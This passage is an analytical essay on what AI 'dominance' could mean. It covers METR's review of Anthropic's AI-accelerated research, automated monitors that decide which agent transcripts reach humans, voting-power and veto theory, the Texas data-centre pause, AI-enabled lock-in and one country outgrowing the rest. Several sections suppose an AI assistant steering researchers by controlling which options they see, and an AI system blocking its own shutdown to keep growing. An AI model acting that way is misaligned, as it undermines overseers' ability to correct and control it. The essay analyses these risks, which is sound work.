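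METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, conducted the one substantial outside check, spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found Anthropic had made roughly two years of progress in one year, and that human researchers remain in control and use AI mostly as an assistant. METR also saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says many of METR's conclusions match his own, including, in his summary, that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

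Other people can't easily check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. That may be a good reason, but the redactions mean the public has to rely on METR's judgement about evidence that METR itself found open to several interpretations.

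### Approving what the systems propose

Even if the figures are accurate, people might be deciding in name only. A researcher who approves whatever an AI system recommends has the right to reject any recommendation, but in practice the system makes the decisions.

This worry is reasonable because agents produce so much work. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change. People see even less of what the agents do along the way. Raj reports that about 30,000 agents are at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. One automated monitor checks their actions before they happen and blocks about one decision in 47,000. The monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those reach a human. Automated systems therefore choose which transcripts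 people see, though people can still decide what to do about them.

Approval rates are weak evidence of whether people are really deciding. Imagine two managers who each approve 99 of every 100 proposals. One reads them all carefully and approves most of them because her assistant knows what she wants, while the other signs without reading. Their records look the same until a bad proposal arrives. A company could test its reviewers by mixing in proposals they should reject and checking whether they do.

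Reviewers may also defer because the system's advice is usually better than their own judgement. Anthropic picked 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point and asked each one what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then compared the answers with the researcher's choice. Anthropic's best model in November 2025 beat the researcher 51 per cent of the time, and its best model in April 2026 did so 64 per cent of the time. Anthropic had chosen these moments because the researcher could have done better. On 127 others, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models did better only about 20 per cent of the time.

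A researcher who always followed the model would therefore lose many of her own best decisions. But she can't know beforehand when her judgment will be better than the model's, and each improvement in the models gives her more reason to defer. People could give up control in this way through a series of sensible choices, without any system trying to take it from them. They could take it back as long as they could still judge the work and were willing to accept the downsides of overruling the system.

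### Setting the agenda

Counting decisions also misses the power to control which issues come up for decision. In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz criticised colleagues who studied power by looking at important disputes and recording who won. They argued that a person or group also exercises power by keeping threatening issues from being raised. One of their examples is a professor who decides to attack a long-standing policy at a faculty meeting but then stays silent, perhaps because he fears looking disloyal or expects to be in a minority. Since no vote takes place, a record of votes would not show the power that kept him quiet.

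Somebody who controls the agenda can even determine the result of a vote without having a vote. Suppose that a committee of three has to choose one research project and that its members rank the options like this:

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | vision | speech | robotics |
| Omar | speech | robotics | vision |
| Petra | robotics | vision | speech |

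A committee is choosing one of three projects. A majority prefers vision to speech, a majority prefers speech to robotics, and a majority prefers robotics to vision. The chair has no vote, so the minutes will record only the members' votes, but she decides which two projects the committee compares first, and the winner then faces the third. If she wants vision, she starts with speech against robotics, and speech wins and then loses to vision. She can make any of the three win by holding it back until the second round, as long as the members vote for their real preference each time.

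An AI assistant might be in a similar position if it lists the experiments a researcher chooses from, or summarises the results she reads before choosing. OpenAI's classification has separate categories for deciding what to work on, designing research ideas, analysing experiments and communicating findings. An agent could do very little of the deciding and still greatly influence the decisions through the other three. OpenAI's figures do not show that this is happening, but they could not rule it out. To find out, somebody would have to trace where the options came from and which ones never reached a person.

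Agenda-setting gives control only while the others accept the agenda. The chair loses her power if the members can choose the order of the votes. Similarly, a researcher can limit an assistant's control by asking for more options, reading the raw results or consulting a different system. These checks take up some of the time that people hoped to save by using the assistant.

### What being in control requires

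People usually want more from control than the power to settle decisions. A government may have the final say on whether a bridge is built, but it is hardly in control of the country's transport if its bridges keep collapsing. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* therefore proposes a wider definition of control: the ability to set goals that are attainable but not inevitable, and to achieve them reliably.

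The paper gives four requirements for control. Whoever is in control must be able to set goals and change them later. They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting. They need enough different responses, and enough strength and speed, to deal with whatever gets in the way. The people or systems they rely on must have goals that fit well enough with theirs.

By the companies' own account, people in AI laboratories still meet the first requirement, but the other three are less secure. People increasingly depend on automated monitors to sense what is happening, and they already review code more slowly than it is produced. It is also uncertain whether the systems' goals will fit with people's. OpenAI writes that it cannot assume alignment and safety will keep pace with capabilities, and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. People could therefore go on setting every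 goal and still lose control in the wider sense, because they would no longer reliably get what they ask for.

Control in this sense also depends on who is supposed to have it and at what level. An engineer may no longer control how a piece of code works, while her company still decides whether to release the product. The company may in turn have no control over the industry's pace. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but it thinks a pause by one company would mostly change who is in front. Developers together could slow the industry, but they cannot yet decide as a group to do so.

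*Reframing AI Loss of Control* adds that people can lose control without any AI system gaining it, because disruption alone can cause the loss. If every developer would like to slow down but none will go first, nobody controls the pace of development, even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks. Evidence that humanity is losing control therefore doesn't by itself show that AI systems, or anyone else, are gaining it.

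## Dominance as the power to block

A veto lets a party stop something but not choose what happens instead. A neighbour who can block plans for a new house can keep the plot empty, but she can't use that power to get a park built there.

She may get more than an empty plot by bargaining. If the builder would prefer a one-storey house to none, she can offer to approve that. But this works only if somebody wants to build and believes she would refuse anything taller.

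### Preventing action and initiating it

The sociologist James Coleman, in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (1968, best known in its 1971 version), measured a member's power to prevent action separately from the power to initiate it. He considered every possible combination of the members' yes and no votes. A member's power to prevent action is the fraction of passing combinations that would fail if that member switched to no. The power to initiate action is the fraction of failing combinations that would pass if that member switched to yes. The Banzhaf index counts the same switches but combines both powers in one number.

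Suppose Rosa has 40 votes on a committee, and Sam, Tariq and Uma have 20 each. A proposal needs 75 of the 100 votes. The other three have only 60 votes together, so nothing passes without Rosa. The four members can vote yes or no in 16 combinations, and a proposal passes in four of them, when Rosa and exactly two others vote yes or when all four do.

Rosa could defeat the proposal in all four cases where it passes, so her power to prevent action is 4/4, or 1. Of the 12 failed votes, she could turn four into successes, so her power to initiate action is 4/12, or a third. In another four she had already voted yes and lost. The committee's own power to act, which is the fraction of all possible votes that succeed, is 4/16.

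With a threshold of 51 votes, Rosa would have no veto, because the other three could outvote her.

| | 51 votes needed | 75 votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rosa's power to prevent action | 3/4 | 1 |
| Rosa's power to initiate action | 3/4 | 1/3 |
| Sam's power to prevent action | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Sam's power to initiate action | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| The committee's power to act | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The higher threshold gives Rosa a veto but takes away more than half of her power to get things done. Sam also becomes more able to block decisions and less able to initiate them.

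Coleman found that the rules of the United Nations Security Council had left it almost unable to act from the start. It originally had 11 members, and a resolution needed seven votes, including those of all five permanent members. Only 57 of the 2,048 possible combinations of votes, or 2.8 per cent, would pass a resolution. The Council now has 15 members and requires nine votes, which lowers the figure to 2.6 per cent. These figures don't measure how often the Council acts. It passes many resolutions because members negotiate beforehand and a permanent member can abstain without blocking.

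### A sixth of the votes at the IMF

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial difficulty, gives its members votes largely according to their financial contributions. The United States has 16.49 per cent of the votes. Routine decisions, such as approving a loan, need half the votes, so the United States can neither pass nor block them alone. But major decisions need 85 per cent, and all the other members together have only 83.51 per cent. The United States can therefore block any major decision, although it needs support from members with another 68.51 per cent of the votes to pass one.

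Leech (2002), in *The use of Coleman's power indices to inform the choice of voting rule*, calculated both of Coleman's measures for the IMF. At the 85 per cent threshold, the United States has total power to prevent action but almost no power to initiate it.

John Maynard Keynes, who led the British side in the negotiations that created the IMF, pointed out this drawback in 1943. The Americans, who then had 33 per cent of the votes, wanted major decisions to need a four-fifths majority. Keynes argued that this would limit their power to make changes as much as it increased their power to block them, and would also let other small groups block decisions. Gold-producing countries, for example, might stop the United States from raising the gold value of the dollar. Leech explains that the Americans wanted a veto anyway because they did not trust the new institutions. Accepting less power to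 make changes in return for a veto makes sense for a country that is fairly content with the existing rules and fears what others might do to them.

A country with a veto can block a change just by failing to act. By April 2015, most IMF members had approved reforms agreed in 2010, but the reforms could not take effect without US approval, which by law required authorisation from Congress (Congressional Research Service, 2015). Congress did not authorise them until that December.

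The same thing has happened with a more recent reform. In December 2023, according to the IMF (2023), governors with 92.86 per cent of the votes supported a 50 per cent increase in quotas. The increase takes effect only when members with 85 per cent of the quotas consent, and by October 2025 members with 72.78 per cent had done so, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent Under the 16th GRQ*. The journalist David Lawder reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, promised to seek approval from Congress, but a spending bill passed in March 2026 left the increase out. In May the IMF extended the deadline to 15 November, according to its *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026). So the United States was holding up a change that its Treasury said it wanted. The increase would not even threaten the American veto, because it leaves voting shares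 unchanged, as the Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform* explains.

### More vetoes, more stability

In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis defined a veto player as a person or group that must agree before the status quo can change. He showed that adding veto players can make policy more stable but never less, because each new one can only remove options from those that everybody accepts.

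For example, suppose a tax rate is 30 per cent and each politician prefers rates closer to her favourite. A prime minister whose favourite is 40 will accept anything between 30 and 50, so if only she has a veto, the rate can move anywhere in that range. A coalition partner whose favourite is 36 will accept only rates between 30 and 42, so giving him a veto too narrows the range to those rates. If a third politician with a favourite of 25 also gets a veto, the rate can't change at all, because the third politician accepts nothing above 30 and the other two accept nothing below it.

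The effect depends on how much veto players disagree as well as on how many there are. A fourth politician whose favourite was 38 would have changed nothing, because he would accept every rate that the first two both accept. Similarly, if a hundred AI companies all wanted exactly the same rules and each had a veto, together they could block no more than one of them could alone.

A veto keeps a rule in place, but the rule's effect may still change. If a party blocks every increase in a minimum wage while prices rise by 3 per cent a year, the wage loses half its purchasing power in about 23 years. The party may have wanted that result, but if it blocked the increases to keep things as they were, it has failed.

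### Nuclear deterrence

A small state can deter a much richer one from attacking it if it has second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. This requires that some of its weapons survive, that somebody with authority can still order their use, and that the warheads can get past the attacker's defences. States protect their weapons by hiding them in submarines, moving them on trucks or keeping them in hardened silos.

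Even a small arsenal can make a first strike very risky. Suppose a state has 20 mobile launchers and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each one. If these chances are independent, at least one launcher survives about 88 per cent of the time. To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying all 20, the attacker would need about a 99.5 per cent chance against each. But the chances may not be independent, because a new sensor that could find one hidden launcher might find them all.

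North Korea's economy is roughly a thousandth the size of America's by most estimates, yet its nuclear weapons give the United States a strong reason not to invade. North Korea's ability to shell Seoul and its treaty with China are other reasons.

A deterrent is less certain to work than a veto in a vote. If Rosa votes no, the proposal fails, whatever the others think of it. North Korea can't guarantee that nobody will attack, but it can threaten enough damage that an attack would not be worthwhile for an attacker who believes the threat and cares about the losses.

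This also explains why a deterrent doesn't stop peaceful growth. A state might plausibly retaliate against an invasion that would destroy it anyway. But it would be very unlikely to start a nuclear war over one new factory, so a rival can outgrow it one factory at a time. A deterrent might even protect Earth without stopping AI systems from taking the rest of the galaxy.

Growth can eventually weaken the deterrent too, because a richer rival can afford more sensors and interceptors. The dominance doctrine that Amadori and colleagues describe relies on a forecast that AI will make this possible quickly.

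### The Texas pause on data centres

On 3 August 2026 the governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, held up a large part of the planned growth in AI computing without owning any of it. He ordered an audit of all data centres seeking to connect to the main Texas grid and said none could move forward until the audit was complete. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) justifies the order by citing requests to the grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), for about 474 gigawatts, more than five times its record peak demand. About 90 per cent of these requests came from data centres.

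The same day, ERCOT paused its first group study of large power users and stopped approving the connection of data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more, according to the National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. Its audit also covers smaller projects above 25 megawatts. Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026) notes that the order is not a moratorium on building data centres. About 50 Texas counties lie outside ERCOT's region. The National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) suggests that projects there may be exempt, and so may projects that generate all their own power on site.

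The pause affected less than 474 gigawatts of real construction because many of the requests were speculative. In September ERCOT put only 66.4 gigawatts in its top tier and excluded 302.2 from the group study. The research firm BloombergNEF estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 gigawatts and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*).

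On 21 September Abbott also told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centres, but some went through anyway. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that campaigners noticed this in October, and that the regulator then suspended the permits, shut down its automated filing system and asked for paper applications. A veto of this kind works only if officials and their software carry it out.

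The regulator was issuing permits again by 16 November. The National Law Review found no sign by 28 November that the pause on grid connections had ended, although some news reports took the return of permits to mean that Texas had lifted the whole freeze. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (3 December 2026) reports that ERCOT planned to finish the audit by 10 December and present it to the state's utility commission on 17 December.

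Abbott lost re-election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, who takes office in January and has promised a moratorium until legislators pass new laws. The power to pause connections belongs to the governor's office, so Texas may continue to block data centres after Abbott, who started the pause, leaves.

### How vetoes erode

A party can keep the legal right to a veto but lose it in practice, for example when others find a route that doesn't need its consent. After Abbott's order, Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) advised developers in a hurry to consider ways of starting operations without ERCOT's process. Some are building their own power plants, according to Tom's Hardware's *Texas lifts freeze on 1,800+ data center projects in Greg Abbott U-turn*. Gas turbines usually need an air permit, so the environmental pause also obstructed that route until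 the pause ended. Developers can also build in other states.

Countries unhappy with the American veto at the IMF have also created a separate lender. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa agreed to found the New Development Bank in 2014, while the IMF's 2010 reforms were still stalled. The United States is not a member (Congressional Research Service, 2026), so it has no vote there. But the founders only partly avoided the American veto, because the bank finances development projects and doesn't replace the IMF's rescue loans.

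A veto can also become too risky to use. No British monarch has refused assent to a bill since 1708. The king still has the legal power, but refusing would probably cause a constitutional crisis that he could lose. Something similar could happen to human vetoes over AI. A hospital that uses an AI system for a few appointments can switch it off in an afternoon. If the system later runs the pharmacy, the rotas and the intensive care monitors, and the staff have forgotten how to work without it, switching it off might kill patients. The hospital could still do it, but would only do so to prevent something worse.

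Finally, others may persuade the holder not to refuse. This need not be a loss, since changing her mind after hearing good evidence is a sensible use of her power. But an AI system that chose what she read could get her to approve anything, much like the research assistant that sets the agenda. To tell these cases apart, we would have to ask whether she would still approve if she understood the proposal and its alternatives.

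### Two inferences

If humans really have a veto over some action, then no AI system controls whether that action happens, because a party in control gets what it chooses whatever the others do. People sometimes reassure themselves that nobody dominates humans because humans can always refuse, but a veto covers only the action it applies to. AI systems might still hold most resources, control other decisions or do things that need nobody's permission.

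The premise also treats "humans" as a single agent. Leech discusses an example of Coleman's in which any farmer beside a stream can pollute it without asking the others. If there are ten farmers, 1,023 of the 1,024 combinations of choices lead to pollution. A given farmer could have kept the stream clean by refusing in only one of those 1,023, the one in which she alone pollutes. She is free to refuse, but has almost no power to prevent pollution. If any one of ten companies could release a dangerous AI system, each company would be in the same position. Humans would have a veto only if they could make all ten refuse, and they would keep it only while they could bear the consequences of refusing and nobody could find a way around the veto.

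The opposite inference, that AI systems rule if they can block our decisions, fails because blocking decisions isn't the same as making them. Train drivers can stop the trains by striking, but they don't choose the timetable. Each permanent member of the Security Council can block a resolution that the other four want, but they can't all rule the Council when they disagree. Similarly, an AI system that could refuse to run a power station would have a veto over its operation, but that wouldn't let it decide where the electricity went.

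It might get that power by bargaining, if people needed the electricity and had no other supplier. Each additional thing it could block would strengthen its position, especially attempts to replace it. A system that was already growing fast might need little more than a veto over its own shutdown, because it would keep growing by default. To stop that growth, people would have to cut off its chips, electricity or customers before it could block those measures too.

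## Dominance as shaping the long-run future

A party shapes the long-run future if it makes the lasting outcome notably different, even if it later loses its wealth, its votes and its power to block anything. People who say that AI will "shape the future" often make the stronger claim that AI systems will steer events towards what those systems intend, or will fix the outcome so that nobody can change it later.

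### Making a difference, steering and fixing

In 1930 the American chemist Thomas Midgley presented a new refrigerant, a chlorofluorocarbon (CFC), as a safe replacement for toxic ones. CFCs damaged the ozone layer, but Midgley died before this was known. He made a large difference without aiming for that result. He didn't make the damage permanent either, since governments agreed in 1987 to cut CFC production and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. And if another chemist would have introduced CFCs a year later, Midgley made much less difference than it seems.

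The campaign against smallpox is an example of steering the long-run future. In 1967 the World Health Organization set out to eradicate the disease within ten years, and the last natural case occurred in 1977. But the campaign could not guarantee that the outcome would last. A woman in Birmingham died of smallpox in 1978 after the virus escaped from a laboratory, and laboratories in the United States and Russia still keep samples.

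The delegates who wrote the US Constitution in 1787 came closer to making something permanent. Each state has two senators, and the Constitution forbids any amendment that takes away a state's equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent. Wyoming, with fewer than 600,000 people, still has as many senators as California, with about 39 million. James Madison helped entrench this rule even though he had argued that larger states should have more votes. The rule has also outlasted his family's ownership of his plantation, which his widow sold in 1844 when she was short of money. But it holds only because later Americans have kept obeying the Constitution.

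AI will almost certainly affect the long-run future. To steer it, AI systems would also need to have goals and achieve them. They could fix its course only if something stopped everyone else from undoing the result.

### Traders who move prices after losing their wealth

The market-selection theorems are about whether traders with false beliefs keep their wealth. The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that traders who lose their wealth can't affect prices in the long run, but *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2006) showed that they can.

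The 2004 draft of Kogan and colleagues' paper starts with an example in which a stock pays an uncertain dividend between 0 and 1, and high dividends are more likely than low ones. The dividend is all people have to consume. A bond always pays 1. If everyone has logarithmic preferences, meaning that each doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction, the stock costs half as much as the bond.

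A newcomer buys claims on 99.9 per cent of all consumption if the dividend falls below 0.001, and on a tiny fixed amount otherwise. The chance of such a low dividend is one in a million, so the newcomer needs only about 0.3 per cent of all wealth. But the others would have very little left to consume if it happened, so they now value anything that would pay them then. The bond would pay and the stock hardly would, so the stock falls to about a quarter of the bond's price.

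In the main model, a mistaken belief leads a trader to make similar bets. Two traders each start with half of a stock that pays a single dividend at a distant date. They trade the stock and a bond until then, when they consume all their wealth. News about the dividend fluctuates randomly around a steady growth rate. One trader knows this rate, while the other has it wrong and never learns. If both have logarithmic preferences, the mistaken trader's share of wealth shrinks towards zero as the final date moves further away, because the accurate trader holds the portfolio that grows fastest in the long run.

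Suppose the true growth rate is 5 per cent a year, with a volatility of 15 per cent, the mistaken trader believes it is 0.5 per cent, and the final date is 400 years away. If the random shocks have cancelled out by year 150, the model's formulas give this pessimist about 0.1 per cent of the wealth, yet the stock costs only about 1 per cent of what it would without him. He can have this effect without borrowing heavily. By holding relatively little stock for a long time, he has in effect bet on very low dividends, and the value of consumption in those unlikely cases still lowers the price.

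The pessimist affects the price but doesn't try to control it, since he takes it as given and only wants to be well off if dividends collapse. He also doesn't set it permanently, because his effect fades after about year 200. In general, the effect lasts for a fraction 2/(2γ − η) of the time to the final date, where γ is relative risk aversion, a measure of how much traders dislike gambling with a given percentage of their wealth, and η is the error in the estimated growth rate divided by the square of the volatility. Logarithmic preferences have a γ of 1 and this pessimist has an η of −2, so the fraction is one half.

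More cautious traders can produce other results. With a relative risk aversion of 3 and the same volatility, the model gives these:

| Mistaken trader's estimate of yearly growth | Who ends up with nearly all the wealth | Whose beliefs affect the price |
|---|---|---|
| too low | the accurate trader | both traders' for a fixed fraction of the time, then only the accurate trader's |
| too high by less than 9 points | the mistaken trader | both traders' for a fixed fraction of the time, then only the mistaken trader's |
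| too high by more than 9 points | the accurate trader | in the long run, only the accurate trader's |

A cautious trader with accurate beliefs holds less stock than the fastest-growing portfolio does, so mild optimism increases the trader's wealth by bringing their holdings closer to that portfolio. A very optimistic trader loses both wealth and influence, so whether a trader can lose one and keep the other depends on the kind of mistake they make.

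Whether a trader with inaccurate beliefs keeps influencing prices also depends on the kind of economy. *Market Selection* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2009) models people who consume throughout an endless future, instead of only at a final date as in the 2006 model. If either total consumption or relative risk aversion stays within fixed bounds, a trader whose beliefs keep diverging from more accurate ones eventually loses both wealth and influence. The 2006 model meets this condition because it assumes constant relative risk aversion. Kogan and colleagues attribute the different result partly to the change in when people consume and partly to a stricter test of influence. The new test is based on the prices of claims on single future events, and some long-lived assets may stay mispriced even when a trader fails it.

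Influence can survive the loss of wealth in this setting only if people's aversion to risk rises without limit as they grow richer. The mistaken trader's influence then depends on how much their share of consumption fluctuates, rather than how large it is. Very cautious people care about small fluctuations, so a share that shrinks towards zero can still move prices. A mistaken trader can also keep half of all consumption but have no lasting effect on prices.

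### Outcomes that nobody chose

Competition can produce a lasting result that none of the competitors wanted. Suppose ten companies sell the same service, and managers at each one check every decision an AI system makes. The checks add 10 per cent to costs. All ten companies would like the whole industry to keep the checks, because they worry about rare disasters, but customers buy from whoever is cheapest. Once one company drops the checks, the others have to follow or close. A few years later no company checks its AI system's decisions, and because prices have fallen along with costs, none makes more profit than before.

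No company controlled this outcome. Each could have kept its own checks, but would have gone out of business while the rest carried on. Even the first company to drop its checks made little difference, since another would soon have done so instead. In this example, the AI systems own nothing, do what the companies ask and have no veto. Yet AI shaped the outcome, because the companies could not have switched to cheap, unchecked decisions without it.

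"AI shapes the future" can therefore be true in the same way as "printing shaped the Reformation." Printing helped Protestantism spread, but that doesn't mean printing presses ruled Europe. The claim about AI is easier to misread because some AI systems may pursue goals, so it could be about an agent as well as a technology.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) mentions a historical case in which competition led a country to reverse a choice. Japan had almost completely suppressed the use of guns while it was isolated. After an American fleet arrived in 1853, the Japanese government took up firearms again, presumably because it feared conflict with well-equipped outsiders.

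Competitors can sometimes escape this result by agreeing on a rule that somebody enforces. A law requiring checks would let all ten companies keep them, and whoever made the law would control the outcome. Even without a law, the companies might keep the checks if disasters cost them more than 10 per cent. Writers on gradual disempowerment worry about cases where neither happens and people lose influence through many competitive choices.

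### How an institution could last for millions of years

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman ask whether anyone could stop this kind of change altogether. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

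Under one definition, a feature of the future is locked in once uncertainty about how it will turn out has fallen sharply. Human extinction would be a lock-in, and so would the departure of many independent groups into space if this made coordination permanently impossible. Nobody has to intend a lock-in or benefit from it. The definition also covers a thoughtful society that is free to change its mind but very unlikely to, so it is broader than preventing later parties from changing an outcome.

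To last, an institution first has to preserve its values. Written rules leave gaps, and nobody can ask the writers of the Bible what they think of a new technology. An institution with AGI could store whole minds that understand its purpose and consult them about new cases. Computers can protect such data by keeping several copies and using the version most of them share. If each of three copies independently has a one in a thousand chance of an error at a given point, the majority is wrong there about three times in a million. Storing the copies in many places would also protect the data from local disasters.

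The institution then needs somebody to carry out its wishes. Human officials and soldiers have their own ambitions and can desert or stage a coup, so it would replace them with AI systems that share its goals. Nobody yet knows how to build such systems reliably. Finnveden and his co-authors think that lock-in requires only an easier version of this problem, because human-level systems would be enough and a dominant institution could ban less reliable competing systems. It could therefore use slow and expensive testing methods.

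Even loyal systems might change as they learn. To guard against this, the institution could regularly reset them to an earlier state, or run a fresh copy of the original mind to judge important questions. It could also give several copies the arguments in different orders and then have them vote. Voting would reduce random errors, but it wouldn't help if the same persuasive argument misled every copy. To avoid that, the institution could keep its systems away from dangerous ideas, or even halt progress in philosophy and technology.

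Finally, the institution has to stop everyone else from overthrowing it. One extreme method would be to have an AI system watch each person constantly. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, renting chips with roughly the computing speed of a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. Watching 8 billion people at that price would cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the world's output at the time. If the price fell a thousandfold, the cost would be less than 1 per cent of that output. Computing has become between 6 and 300 times cheaper per decade, so a thousandfold fall would take about 12 to 39 years at past rates. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that far less surveillance would probably be enough, as long as the institution could stop people from building powerful weapons or escaping into space.

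Several things could still break the lock-in. An alien civilisation might be stronger, usable energy will eventually run out, and some unforeseen physical event could affect the whole universe. If careful moral reasoning always leads to the same conclusions, institutions that allow it could not preserve many different sets of values. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also say they can't rule out every source of drift in the systems' values, and they are unsure whether a hacker could do more damage in a very centralised world. They are most confident about an institution that stays on Earth for millions of years, since it could stagnate.

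Their argument shows at most that such an institution is feasible. They suppose that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up, or that it already has "uncontested military and economic dominance". They explain how a dominant party could stay dominant, so the claim that AI companies or AI systems will become dominant needs a separate argument.

They do give one reason to expect lock-in without a plan. If the world has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. At one in a thousand a year, for example, the probability of entering one within a thousand years is about 63 per cent. But if the yearly chance shrinks over time, the total probability could stay well below 1.

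### Decisions made in a hurry

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect people to make decisions with lasting effects long before anyone has uncontested dominance. They argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Governments would then face a rapid series of decisions that are hard to reverse, such as what rights to give digital beings and who may claim resources in space.

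To show how little time this would leave, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times faster. The first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Because people would still think at their normal speed, it would be as if they were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

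In such conditions, somebody could easily make a lasting difference without steering. An official who approves a rushed treaty on space might affect what happens for centuries in ways she never considered. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore oppose leaving every problem to a future AI that has the right goals and is smarter than people. Some problems will arrive before that AI does, and some solutions will be available only early on. For instance, countries might agree to share power while none of them knows who will lead, but once one is ahead, it would have less reason to sign.

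Rapid change could also undo early decisions. *AGI and Lock-in* lists new technology among the main reasons that past governments fell. In a decade of accelerated change, a treaty signed in the first year might be irrelevant by the fifth. An early decision is more likely to last if it creates something that defends it, such as a court, an army or a group of people who benefit from it.

### What a large share would need in order to last

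A large share at one time gives lasting influence only if the holder keeps it and continues to use it for the same ends. Keeping property depends on other people respecting the owner's claim or on force. Russian landlords owned vast estates until 1917, when the new Bolshevik government abolished their ownership without compensation.

A dominant actor also has to escape later shocks, such as an invasion, a new technology or a competitor that grows even faster. The Aztec empire dominated central Mexico for about a century before the Spanish and their local allies conquered it.

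Steering the long-run future also requires that the holder's own goals not drift. Henry Ford and his son Edsel gave the Ford Foundation a fortune, but in 1976 Henry Ford II resigned from its board, complaining that its work showed little appreciation of the capitalism that had paid for it. The foundation still has its fortune and its influence, but that influence was not the kind he wanted. Such drift prevents steering, though the fortune may still make a difference.

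Small yearly risks add up over long periods. Suppose confiscation, an outside shock and a change of goals each have an independent 0.5 per cent chance of happening in any year. The chance of avoiding all of them is about 22 per cent for a century and about one in three million for a thousand years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, a holder would have to bring the combined risk down to about one in 1.4 million a year.

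Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that a party would not have to secure its long-run position all at once. If it was safe for a few decades, it could use them to make itself safe for a few centuries, and so on. AGI might help by guarding property without human soldiers, detecting threats early and preserving goals exactly. The owners of AI could therefore have better prospects of lasting influence than any earlier owners had. But *AGI and Lock-in* starts from an uncontested position, which a party with 60 per cent of the world's wealth and well-armed rivals does not have. Those rivals would have strong reason to act before it gained one.

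## From outgrowing other countries to world domination

A country might gain an uncontested position just by growing, without attacking anyone. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), the AI researcher Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could do this. He holds his conclusions lightly. His main argument runs like this:

1. After AGI, an economy grows faster the larger it gets.
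2. One country, or a bloc of allies, produces more than half of the world's output.
3. It limits trade and stops others from copying its technology.
4. So it eventually produces more than 99 per cent of the world's output.
5. So it has a decisive strategic advantage, enough for complete world domination.

The first premise describes a feedback loop. Today a country can spend its output on more machines, but it can't quickly produce more workers to run them. AGI and robots would let it buy extra labour, which would produce more output to pay for still more labour. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly. If they are right, the argument fails at this first premise.

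### How 60 per cent becomes 99

If two economies grow at the same constant rate, their shares never change. Davidson instead uses a formula in which an economy that starts with output Y₀ produces, after time t,

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

The growth rate is the constant k times current output, so an economy that is twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose k is 1 and two blocs that don't trade start with 60 and 40 per cent of world output. The leader's output becomes infinite at t = 1/0.6, or about 1.67. By then the laggard's output has only tripled, from 0.4 to 1.2.

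If the leader starts out growing at 3 per cent a year, one unit of t is 20 years. The table gives output as a multiple of the world's starting output.

| Year | Leader's output | Laggard's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 20 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 69% |
| 30 | 6 | 1.0 | 86% |
| 33 | 60 | 1.18 | 98% |
| 33.2 | 150 | 1.19 | 99% |

No real economy can produce an infinite amount, so the formula must stop applying at some point, and the leader's highest share depends on when that happens. If growth hit physical limits once the leader's output had risen tenfold, its share would peak at 86 per cent. To reach 99 per cent, its output would have to grow nearly 200-fold. A bloc that started with 51 per cent would have to grow about 2,400-fold to reach the same share, so a bare majority is enough only if growth can keep accelerating that far.

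Davidson also explains the result in terms of time. A leader with 50 per cent more output than the laggard is about 14 years ahead at today's growth rate of 3 per cent. If it is still 14 years ahead when output doubles every two years, it is seven doublings ahead, so its economy is 128 times larger. He thinks output might eventually double in weeks.

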